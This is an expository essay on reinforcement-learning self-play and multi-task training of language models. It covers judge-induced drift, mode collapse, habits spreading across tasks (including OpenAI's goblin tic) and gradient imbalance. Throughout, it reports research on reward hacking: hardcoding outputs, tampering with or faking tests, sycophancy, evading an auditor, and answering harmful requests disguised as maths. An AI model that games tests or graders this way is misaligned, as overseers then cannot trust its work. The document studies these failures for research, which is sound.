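*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes what looks like this kind of drift. In the paper's method, one small language model plays two roles. As the Challenger it writes queries, and as the Solver it writes several answers to each. A reward model scores the answers, and the Solver's advantages are computed as in Dr. GRPO. The Challenger's reward for a query is the negative of the answers' average score, so its reward is higher for queries that the Solver answers badly. Both roles are trained with a KL penalty.

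In some experiments with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the Solver began to answer most queries in Python, even when that clearly didn't help. Kuba and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the Solver exploited a flaw in the scores. They don't report how much higher the reward model scored Python answers. Still, the example fits the argument closely, because the Solver could choose the form of its answers and the KL penalty didn't prevent the shift to Python.

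They dealt with the problem by adding a second judge, a copy of the original model that scored each query and answer out of 7. This score went into both roles' rewards, and they found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. For the published results they also switched to Skywork, a reward model they found much more reliable. Either change might have prevented the drift to Python.

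The second judge may have introduced a milder drift. Two of its seven points depend only on the query, one for a clearly identifiable task and one for a clear, specific and well-structured instruction. Kuba and colleagues applied their method to a model already trained with ordinary GRPO. The model's win rate against the original Llama model rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on Vicuna, a set of open-ended conversational requests. But the model got worse on Koala, a set of typical chatbot queries, probably because the method favoured structured, orderly training queries.

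Many judges prefer a particular format. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine judges on 50 comparisons in which formatting could mislead them. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the right response 28% to 52% of the time, depending on the judge. With a rubric, they did so 50% to 82% of the time. The comparisons targeted this weakness, so they don't show how often formatting misleads a judge on ordinary requests. But they suggest that a good rubric would reduce the drift on open requests without eliminating it.

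### When a judge scores the problems

The judge in Language Self-Play mainly scored answers. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the judge scores both the problems and the answers. One 3-billion-parameter model serves as proposer, solver and judge. The proposer's reward is the average of three scores between 0 and 1. The first is the judge's rating of the problem's quality, such as whether it is clear and solvable. The second is difficulty, which is 1 minus the average score the judge gives the solver's answers. The third is for format.

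Suppose the judge scores writing problems u higher than other problems of the same quality, and scores answers to them v higher than equally good answers to other problems. If everything else is equal, the proposer's extra reward for a writing problem is

(u − v) / 3

If the judge overrates writing problems and their answers equally, the proposer doesn't drift, because the extra quality reward cancels the lower difficulty reward. The proposer drifts towards writing only if the judge overrates the problems more than the answers. The baseline doesn't remove this difference, because the system subtracts the same average from the rewards for all the proposer's problems.

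Chen and colleagues warn that poor prompts and settings may lead the proposer to write only open-ended writing questions, which makes the model worse on most benchmarks. This is close to what the drift argument predicts. But they give it as an example without measurements and don't trace it to the judge's scores, so the prompts alone might have caused it.

The judge in this system also controls which problems enter the training pool, because only those with a quality score of at least 0.7 get in. As in rejection sampling, an offset can therefore determine which task types get through, even if the proposer doesn't drift. Nonetheless, removing the filter lowered the average score across all benchmarks from 59.9 to 56.2, and the average on benchmarks unlike the starting questions from 44.0 to 33.1. Evidently, a biased filter can be much better than none, since it keeps out broken problems.

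### Narrowing without a judge

A proposer may write fewer kinds of problem over time for reasons other than a judge's preferences. R-Zero, a self-play system for mathematics, uses no LLM judge or verifier during training. It rewards the proposer for problems on which the solver's answers differ, and the reward is highest when half of the answers match the most common one. The proposer still writes fewer kinds of problem over time, even though R-Zero subtracts a penalty for problems that share much of their wording with others in the same batch.

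*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to check whether R-Zero's new problems were equivalent to earlier ones. The share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% over training, even as R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell. The solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks dropped from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6.

The narrowing can begin early. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026), nearly all of it happened between the first and second rounds, and measures based on wording did not show it. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that R-Zero's word-pair diversity fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but mostly because the problems had become much longer and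 so contained more distinct word pairs.

One explanation is that policy gradients amplify whatever is already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show this for a simple policy in which each outcome has its own adjustable weight. The log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

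where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its advantage. With only two outcomes, this is 2p(1 − p) · d, twice the earlier gradient because two weights move instead of one.

Suppose a policy writes good code 50% of the time, good essays 30% and useless answers 20%. The judge scores good code and good essays 1 and useless answers 0. The average score is 0.8, so code and essays both have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying that advantage by each type's probability gives a term of 0.10 for code and 0.06 for essays, so code's lead over essays grows even though the judge has no preference between them. The lead grows more slowly as the useless answers disappear. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO concentrated most of its probability on one region, despite a bonus for exploration. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome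 occurred, the policy covered all four.

This kind of collapse is not inevitable in training with a KL penalty, although Sinha and colleagues say it is. If two kinds of answer earn the same scores, the best policy under the penalty keeps their starting odds. If the judge scores one kind higher by a constant offset, the best policy shifts the odds towards that kind, and longer training does not remove the shift. The penalty can therefore correct drift towards whatever was already common, but it only limits drift caused by a judge's preference.

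Proposers can also start out with a narrow range of problems. Yu, Mou and colleagues had language models write queries without any training or example questions, and found that each model favoured its own range of topics. The two most varied sets had about 11 and 12 effectively distinct kinds of query. Using a human-written collection as examples raised the number to 29. The models' range was narrow even without rewards, so a narrow set of problems early in a run is weak evidence that a judge prefers them. A more convincing test would be to run the same system under two judges with different offsets and compare the problems it writes.

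### Rewards for difficulty and novelty

Self-play systems often reward the proposer for hard problems, which should push it towards tasks the solver does badly. In Language Self-Play, the Challenger earns less reward for an overrated task type, because generous scores make those queries look easy. If practice improves the solver at an underrated type, its scores there rise and the Challenger moves to another type. The difficulty reward thus has a balancing effect that a simple preference for high scores lacks.

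The balance is between the judge's scores, though, not between true abilities. Suppose the judge scores answers about code v points too high, and let q be the solver's true average quality on each type. The Challenger has no reason to prefer either type when

q(code) + v = q(essays)

At that point, the solver is v points worse at code than at essays. Because the judge favours code, the solver has practised it less, which is the opposite of the drift on open requests. This assumes that practice helps with both types, but it shows why knowing which tasks a judge favours isn't enough to predict which way a self-play system will drift.

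Rewarding difficulty can also produce problems that are hard for the wrong reasons. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to write and prove mathematical statements in the proof-checking language Lean. When rewarded for difficulty alone, the proposer began writing long, convoluted statements with parts joined by "or". Such statements made up under 10% of the original problems but eventually almost all of the proposer's.

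Adding a language model as judge prevented this. The judge scored each new problem on whether it was clear and related to a particular unsolved problem, and the system multiplied this score by the difficulty reward. The share of "or" statements stayed close to the original level. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the target problems with the judge and 65.5% without it. This gain is modest, because their estimates can shift by about a percentage point depending on the data used. They had also revised the judge's instructions by hand after looking for flaws in the generated problems. Even so, this is good evidence that a judge can reduce narrowing as well as cause it.

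A novelty reward can limit the drift, depending on how it groups problems. Suppose the system penalises each problem by the share of the batch that belongs to the same task type. With a penalty weight of 1 and an offset of 0.5, the two types earn equal rewards when their shares differ by 0.5, so the proposer settles at 75% and 25%. That is much less lopsided than the 99.3% under the KL penalty. R-Zero's penalty has the same form but groups problems by wording. Two coding problems about different subjects would fall into different groups, so the penalty would do little to stop a drift towards code.

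Better measures of novelty help. Li, He and colleagues compared problems by the steps needed to solve them and penalised similarity to problems from all earlier rounds. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53% during training, and the solver's mathematics score reached 52.6 after five rounds. But more than half of the generated problems were still repeats, and all the problems were mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether the method would keep a balance between mathematics and writing.

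An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many options, has a more predictable effect. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that it is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a policy that gives every option the same probability. If the bonus applies to the choice between two task types, the odds formula still holds, with the bonus's weight replacing β and the starting odds set to even. To keep an offset of 0.5 from pushing the split beyond 60–40, the bonus would need a weight of about 1.2.

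Other methods limit the proposer's options directly. Dineen and colleagues blocked a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch to stop it reusing the same wording. With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the problems became more varied, and an 8-billion-parameter solver's average score rose from 39.4 to 43.8. A 4-billion-parameter solver's score fell from 38.3 to 36.5 with the same setting, but blocking less of the vocabulary raised it from 38.3 to 39.3.

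Yu, Liang and colleagues instead mixed in a small amount of human-written data, at most 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions. The variety and length of the generated problems stayed stable, and an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7, against 53.7 under R-Zero. Human data from one subject tended to help most in that subject, so a developer could steer what the model practises by choosing the mix of examples. A developer who can label task types could also specify which type of problem the proposer writes each time. Each comparison would then involve only one type, so a fixed offset would cancel again.

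## The case that a taste learned in one task spreads to others

A developer can stop a policy from drifting towards favoured tasks by fixing the task type of every prompt, but the policy still learns the judge's task-specific tastes, such as a liking for warm openings in replies about break-ups. Because the same weights also produce the model's bug reports and proofs, training that makes warm openings more likely in replies about break-ups may make them more likely everywhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a local shortcut can become a pattern that persists across tasks, formats and evaluators. On this view, the main harm from a judge's taste occurs outside the task where the judge applied it.

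Reward models can favour something as narrow as a single word. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy trained on a reward model's scores alone came to use "galactic" in almost all of its stories, whatever the prompt. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Both habits developed in tasks the reward model was scoring, so they don't show a taste spreading to other tasks. The clearest public case of that kind of spread involves goblins.

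### The goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt (instructions the model reads before the user's message) described a playful, nerdy mentor. During reinforcement learning, a reward signal encouraged responses that suited this personality. OpenAI's models developed an odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to that signal.

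The first sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a researcher who had seen a few goblins asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew with GPT-5.4 and was now clearly concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This concentration alone doesn't show that the reward caused the habit, because a prompt that asks for playful language might produce a few goblins without any training.

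OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to audit the rewards. Codex compared responses written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward scored the responses containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A table of average scores by task type would not have shown the problem.

The audit isolates the cause less well than the test by Xu and colleagues, who changed only the surface of a response. Responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the bonus was. For the policy, it makes little difference whether the reward model rewarded the goblins or the jokes they came with, because training makes the whole response more probable, including the goblin.

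To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions of creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The same proportional rise can still produce very different absolute increases. If 4% of Nerdy responses and 0.05% of other responses mentioned goblins at the start, tripling both would give 12% and 0.15%. Most users would rarely notice the second change, although it would add up across ChatGPT's many responses.

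OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. Its supervised fine-tuning data, the example responses that a model learns to imitate, contained many mentions of both creatures. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

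OpenAI explains the growth as a feedback loop. Playful responses earn higher rewards, and some of them mention creatures, so the policy learns to write about creatures more often. Some of its responses then become fine-tuning data, and a model trained on them mentions creatures even more often.

A habit can thus spread in two ways, through shared weights during reinforcement learning and through the reuse of a model's outputs as later training data. Creature mentions also rose without the Nerdy prompt, which is evidence for the first. That evidence would be stronger with a comparison run that left out the Nerdy reward, since another reward might have encouraged creatures in both conditions. The evidence for the second is that GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 may also have trained on the faulty reward before it was removed, so it's unclear how much of the habit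 came from the data.

### How shared weights carry a habit

Suppose the policy gives response y′ to prompt x′, and the response earns an advantage A. The update that follows also changes the probability of a different response y to a different prompt x, by approximately

change in log π(y | x) ≈ step size × A × K

where K = ∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)

K, the dot product of two directions in weight space, measures how much making one response more probable also makes another more probable. If each prompt had its own weights, K would be zero for any two different prompts, and a habit learned on one could not spread to the other.

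Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known formula that adds up these effects over all N training prompts:

rate of change of log π(y | x) = (1/N) · Σ Cov( r(x′, y′), K )

The sum runs over the prompts x′, and each covariance is taken over the responses the policy might write to x′. Let y be a response with a goblin in it, and suppose that K is larger when y′ has one too. Prompts on which the judge rewards goblins make y more likely, prompts on which it penalizes them make y less likely, and prompts on which the score is unrelated to goblins contribute nothing. A habit can therefore spread from a small part of the training data if the judges elsewhere don't penalize it. This may be what happened at OpenAI, because a goblin in an otherwise good answer probably lowered the other rewards very little.

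Li and colleagues tested the two-way push on a network with 101,706 parameters, which answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in some runs and the same for all 64 in others. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. GRPO lowered this share by about 10 percentage points when each problem had a different wrong answer, and raised it by about 66 points when all the problems shared one. The share began to rise instead of fall when roughly a quarter of the problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

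In another set of runs, each problem got its own copy of the network, and the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference, which is good evidence that shared weights caused the effect. The direction of the effect is less dependable, because large training steps amplified even an error that the verifier accepted on a single problem. The experiment also repeats the same wrong answer, whereas a habit such as flattery takes a different form in every response.

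### Faulty rewards on one task type

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, examined whether reward hacking spreads between quite different tasks. They used PPO to train a policy to exploit a reward model in one domain, then tested it in others. The domains included code, where the policy could pass visible tests by hardcoding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests, and sycophancy, which means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

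| Trained to exploit the reward on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Sycophancy | 36.2% | 58.7% |
| Sycophancy | Gaming of code tests | 4.2% | 28.3% |

These behaviours have no wording in common, so something more general than a habit of wording must have spread, perhaps a tendency to do whatever scores well. But the policy also earned reward for evading an auditor, a second network that learned to detect exploitation. Training against the auditor may have taught the policy to exploit rewards more generally than training on an ordinary faulty judge would. Comparing this policy with one trained on sound code rewards would show how much of the rise in sycophancy came from the faulty reward and how much from training on code.

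In a more ordinary set-up, a learned habit also spread from one system prompt to others, though all the problems were coding problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used GRPO to train the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with a faulty grader. A program could get full marks by defining its own test function that always passed. Throughout training, the system prompt described an expert Python programmer. Before training, the model never used the trick. Afterwards, it did so in 49.8% of responses under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward.

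Mentioning goblins in every answer would make a model strange, but not better at one task type than another. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which training on one type of question did make it worse at another. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63 and lowered accuracy on questions labelled B from 0.40 to zero.

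In the idealised version of this experiment, the model is a fixed mixture of characters, and training changes only how often each one appears. The characters compete as the outcomes do in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues. Only scores on the training questions count, so Alice can take over no matter how badly she does on other questions. The reward in this experiment was correct, so this kind of damage can happen even without a biased judge. A judge that favours one character's style could presumably have the same effect. But Barzdukas and colleagues built the conflict into the model on purpose, so their result shows only that such damage is possible.

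### Reuse of a model's outputs

Reusing a model's outputs as training data can pass a habit to a model that never trained on the original faulty reward. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrate this with preference data in *Alignment Tampering*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that, on prompts containing the phrase "can you", its better responses tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not favor the word itself, and when two responses had similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

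The word "AI" became associated with preferred responses because higher-quality responses tended to contain it. In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred response contained "AI", while only the rejected response did in 0.12%. The reward model trained on these pairs couldn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of quality. When Hahm and colleagues gave it new pairs with similar content, it scored the response with "AI" higher in 76.9% of them. Training the original model against this reward model with PPO raised the share of responses containing the word from 19.4% to 100%.

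They then used biased reward models of this kind to train two other models, in which the word had no link to quality. The word's frequency rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These rises are much smaller than the original model's, which suggests that the link between the word and quality in that model caused much of its rise. When the researchers instead mixed the biased pairs into ordinary preference data, a 5% share was enough to make the reward model favour the word when choosing among sampled responses.

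The habit didn't grow when responses with and without the word were equally good, so ranking seems to amplify a habit only if the habit comes with something that raises a response's rank. The loop at OpenAI involved supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate all of its examples and so can pass on a habit without any ranking. Removing a bad reward doesn't remove the examples it has already produced, so OpenAI also had to filter its data.

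### When a taste stays local

A network can learn to behave differently on different prompts, so a habit doesn't have to spread between tasks that share weights. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b with a reward that favoured answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised answering plain ones. After 60 training steps, harmful answers to new requests in maths form had risen from 8% to 82%. They rose somewhat when the requests were rewritten as code, but barely on plain requests. This fits the covariance formula, since training on the plain requests pushed the behaviour down while training on the maths requests pushed it up.

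A judge with a taste in one task type usually won't penalize that taste in all the others. A second experiment by Khursheed and colleagues is closer to that situation. They rewarded the same model in coding environments where it could cheat. On new coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, but it rose only slightly on written tasks such as composing a thank-you note. The written tasks are a weak test, because the model already cheated often on them. Cheating also rose only slightly on a second set of coding tasks, so the habit didn't spread far even within coding.

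Zhao and colleagues tested whether training a habit under a distinct prompt stops it from spreading to other prompts. They fine-tuned small models on responses that mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. After training with the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others. More unusual prompts kept the habit from spreading. The researchers also measured how much a model's internal activity before training differed between its training prompt and no system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four habits, the habit spread less when this difference was larger, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

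One of Zhao and colleagues' training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After models were trained to mention goblins under it, the mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, which was a proportional rise in mentions outside the Nerdy prompt. Mentions can increase several times over under other prompts and still be rare there, and OpenAI's goblins were also concentrated in Nerdy responses. The training also differed, since Zhao and colleagues had their models imitate examples, while OpenAI's model learned from rewards.

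The model's earlier training also matters. Zhao and colleagues first trained a habit with no system prompt, then trained the same habit again under a distinct persona. The table shows how often the habit appeared, averaged over three personas.

| Habit | First stage only: other prompts | Persona stage only: persona's prompt | Persona stage only: other prompts | Both stages: other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
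| Mentioning goblins | 46.4% | 63.8% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Confirming wrong answers | 52.3% | 67.1% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Cheating on code tests | 64.5% | 78.0% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

Without the first stage, persona training left the goblin rate under other prompts at 0.4%. After the first stage, the same training raised that rate from 46.4% to 68.0%, so the habit was no longer confined to the persona. The other two habits were less confined to begin with, although a model may confirm some wrong answers without any special training.

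This suggests that the two routes can reinforce each other. Fine-tuning on data full of goblins would make the habit part of the model's default behaviour, much as the first stage did. The effect of later rewarding goblins under one personality would then spread further than in a model without the habit.

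## The case that the tasks, not the judge, cause the imbalance

Training can be uneven across tasks even when a program scores every answer correctly, because some tasks change the model's shared weights more than others. If this is the main cause of the imbalance, a fairer judge would do little to prevent it.

### Unequal gradients without a judge

In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). A program gave each response 1 point for a correct answer in the right format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for the wrong format. Some runs mixed four quite different tasks: contest programming, a number puzzle called Countdown, questions about financial tables (FinQA) and hard mathematics problems (MATH). Others mixed MATH with basic arithmetic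 and DeepScaleR, a harder mathematics collection. The researchers sampled the tasks in each run with equal probability, so no task could dominate just by having more data.

They then estimated each task's gradient norm separately. The norm of a batch's gradient includes sampling noise, which could make a noisy task look influential, so they split each batch in half and took the dot product of the two halves' gradients. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out and leaves the squared norm of the true gradient. They measured only the last attention block, except in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the first and middle blocks showed the same pattern of dominance.

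In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared norm for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH, and the squared norm for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other mathematics. The other two models were also imbalanced. All tasks share one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so arithmetic trained as if its learning rate were up to about 5.7 times (the square root of 33) that of the other mathematics. A developer who lowers the learning rate to keep arithmetic stable also slows training on every other task.

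### Large gradients and small gains

A large gradient might be desirable if it came from the task with the most left to learn. To check this, Wu and colleagues measured the learning gain of each task at three points in training:

gain at step t = average reward over the next s steps − average reward over the previous s steps

The value of s was 75 for the four-task runs and 25 for the mathematics runs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, programming had the largest gradients but one of the lowest gains. In the second half of training, arithmetic had the lowest gain of the three mathematics tasks, though its gradients were still the largest.

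Arithmetic had little room to improve, since the model ended at 99.2% on the test problems, but this makes its large gradients more surprising. At that accuracy, if errors were spread evenly over problems, about 88% of groups of 16 answers would be entirely correct and so contribute nothing to the gradient.

Wu and colleagues offer an explanation from optimisation theory. Let f be the quantity that training tries to minimise for one task. Under standard assumptions about its shape,

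2μ ≤ ‖∇f‖² / (f − lowest possible f) ≤ 2β

where β and μ are constants that describe how sharply f curves. Within one task, the squared gradient therefore roughly follows the remaining room for improvement. Between tasks it need not, because each task has its own β and μ. For example, if f = ½kx², the squared gradient is k²x² and the room for improvement is ½kx², so the ratio is 2k. Two tasks with the same room for improvement would have squared gradients 33 times apart if one curved 33 times as sharply. The sharply curved task would also need smaller steps to avoid overshooting, whereas its large gradient gives it bigger ones. A language model's objective is far less regular than this, so the example shows only that the mismatch is possible.

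They also tested the idea in training by sampling tasks with larger gradient norms more often, with a minimum of 10% for each task. If the tasks with large gradients had the most to gain, this should have raised average accuracy. The table shows test accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Run | Task | Equal sampling | Sampling by gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks | Programming | 49.16 | 50.70 |
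| | Countdown | 59.00 | 53.00 |
| | MATH | 71.00 | 69.60 |
| | FinQA | 68.71 | 68.62 |
| | Average | 61.97 | 60.48 |
| Mathematics | DeepScaleR | 41.40 | 34.20 |
| | MATH | 68.40 | 64.20 |
| | Arithmetic | 99.20 | 99.60 |
| | Average | 69.67 | 66.00 |

Across the three models, the average fell in five of six comparisons and rose in one, from 63.33 to 64.20 for the smaller Qwen model on mathematics. Chance differences between runs may account for some of the falls. Wu and colleagues describe the sampling in one variant as nearly identical to equal sampling, yet Llama's four-task average was 2.9 points lower than with equal sampling, about twice the fall in the 7-billion-parameter model's four-task average. The results are good evidence that gradient size is a poor guide to where extra training helps, but they don't show that sampling by gradient size reliably does harm.

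It is less clear that the imbalance made any model lopsided. If large gradients had turned the policy into a programming specialist, its programming reward should have risen faster than its rewards on other tasks, but it didn't. Wu and colleagues interpret this as influence going to the wrong task. It could also mean that a task's gradient norm is a poor guide to how much the model improves at it. A run with equalised gradients could show whether the imbalance had held back progress on the small-gradient tasks, but Wu and colleagues leave corrections to future work. The learning gains can't show this, because training on one task in a mixed run also changes the rewards on the others.

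### How equal advantages give unequal gradients

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it might seem to give every task the same influence. The policy gradient shows why it doesn't. Since the gradient is an average of A · ∇ log π, its size obeys

‖∇J‖ ≤ average of |A| · ‖∇ log π(y | x)‖

The scores determine the advantage A, but ∇ log π depends on the model and the text it wrote. Two tasks with the same advantages can therefore have different gradients.

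*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes this more precise. GRPO's advantages for a prompt add up to zero, so any gradient direction that all the responses share cancels out and only the differences between them contribute. Suppose a policy writes two responses to each of three prompts, with advantages of +1 and −1, and only one weight can change.

| Prompt | ∇ log π, better response | ∇ log π, worse response | Average of A · ∇ log π |
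|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Another program | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Proof | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The first program pushes the weight three times as hard as the proof does, or nine times in squared terms. The second pushes it only half as hard as the proof does, because its two responses would move the weight in nearly the same way.

The size of ∇ log π depends partly on the model's uncertainty about the next token. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that when the model is nearly certain, the gradient for a token grows roughly in proportion to its entropy, a measure of that uncertainty. The gradient here is with respect to the logits, the raw numbers that the network turns into probabilities. With only two possible tokens, its length is √2 · (1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. A token with probability 0.99 has a gradient of length 0.014, while one with probability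 0.5 has a gradient 50 times longer, at 0.71.

A task that involves many uncertain choices could therefore produce larger gradients than a more predictable one, even when their advantages are identical. Lv and colleagues found a close link between entropy and gradient size in both mathematics and programming models, but they compared tokens within answers to the same question, not tasks within a mixed run. Whether entropy explains the 15-fold and 33-fold differences is still unknown.

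Wu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Within a task, larger absolute advantages tended to go with larger gradients, but this didn't hold across tasks. At the same absolute advantage, MATH had much smaller gradients than FinQA. Neither average reward nor length explained the differences. FinQA had large gradients and the longest prompts in its group (about 1,162 tokens), while arithmetic had the largest gradients and the shortest prompts in its group (about 105). However, one comparison had only four tasks and the other three, so other differences between the tasks could easily hide an effect of length. Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to inherent differences between the tasks, but say they can't explain why it arises.

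*GoLongRL* (2026), a paper on training with long documents, points out that differences in score spread can also make gradients unequal under algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. These differences can't explain the results of Wu and colleagues, who did divide by it.

### Whether one task's gradient harms another

A large update from one task doesn't necessarily weaken another's. If arithmetic moves the weights by 5.7 in one direction and MATH moves them by 1 at a right angle to it, the combined update still includes MATH's full change. When Zhu and colleagues trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and programming, the weight changes from different tasks were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of around 0.00001. Reinforcement learning on one task also raised accuracy on the others by 2.3 points on average.

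When the two tasks' gradients are at right angles, the arithmetic gradient doesn't reduce MATH's contribution to the update unless something rescales the update. Developers commonly cap the gradient norm of a batch, and Wu and colleagues set the cap at 1. If the combined gradient in the example were scaled down to that cap, MATH's contribution would shrink from 1 to 0.17. If both gradients had length 1, it would shrink only to 0.71. The arithmetic gradient can therefore weaken MATH's contribution without opposing it, although Wu and colleagues don't report how often the cap took effect.

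Gradients in a mixed run may also conflict more than separate runs suggest. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and general chat together and found that the gradient for one task often pointed partly against the other's.

Tasks may interfere with each other even when their gradients are at right angles. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each update raised the probabilities of tokens that the previous one had lowered, weighting larger changes more heavily. Across 16 replicates, this backtracking had a correlation of 0.40 with later damage to a task, while two measures that compared the tasks' gradients at a single moment had correlations of −0.19 and −0.22. The confidence interval for the 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.69, so this evidence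 is modest. If the result holds up, comparing gradients at a single moment is not enough to predict which tasks will suffer.

### Easy and hard instructions

Differences in difficulty between tasks can also cause imbalance through the scores, even when every score is correct. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC, a test of finding the rule behind a few examples. All three have checkable answers. With equal sampling and ordinary GRPO, the model improved more on Countdown than on the other two. ARC also had many more groups in which every response earned the same reward, so it contributed fewer useful prompts to each batch than its share of the sampling suggested.

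The same thing can happen within a single prompt. In *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on prompts with three to five instructions each. A program checked whether the response followed each instruction, and the reward was the number of instructions followed. In a similar run with up to five instructions per prompt, performance on the easy instructions improved consistently. Results on the harder ones varied widely, and some that the model could rarely follow at the start barely improved.

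Two problems make the hard instructions harder for the policy to learn. One is the partial-credit problem that Shang and colleagues found, where the policy can raise its score by learning only the easy instructions. The other is that the policy may never produce a successful response to learn from. If it follows an instruction 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 responses will contain no response that follows it.

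Zhang and colleagues then briefly fine-tuned the models on successful examples of the harder instructions, and afterwards gave more credit for following instructions that few responses in a group followed. Accuracy on IFBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar instructions, rose from 35.1% to 44.3% for the smaller model and from 39.5% to 48.4% for the larger. Fine-tuning alone accounted for a little under half of each gain. The program checked responses the same way throughout, so the models could have learned more from the same correct verdicts. One category, which included requests such as copying the text between the 13th and 43rd characters, stayed at 0% under every method. Some tasks may be too hard for such small models.

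Difficulty doesn't fully explain the imbalance, however. Zhang and colleagues cite the 33-fold difference as a case of easy tasks dominating. That explanation fits arithmetic but not programming, which had the largest gradients of its group even though the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower on it than on any of the other three.

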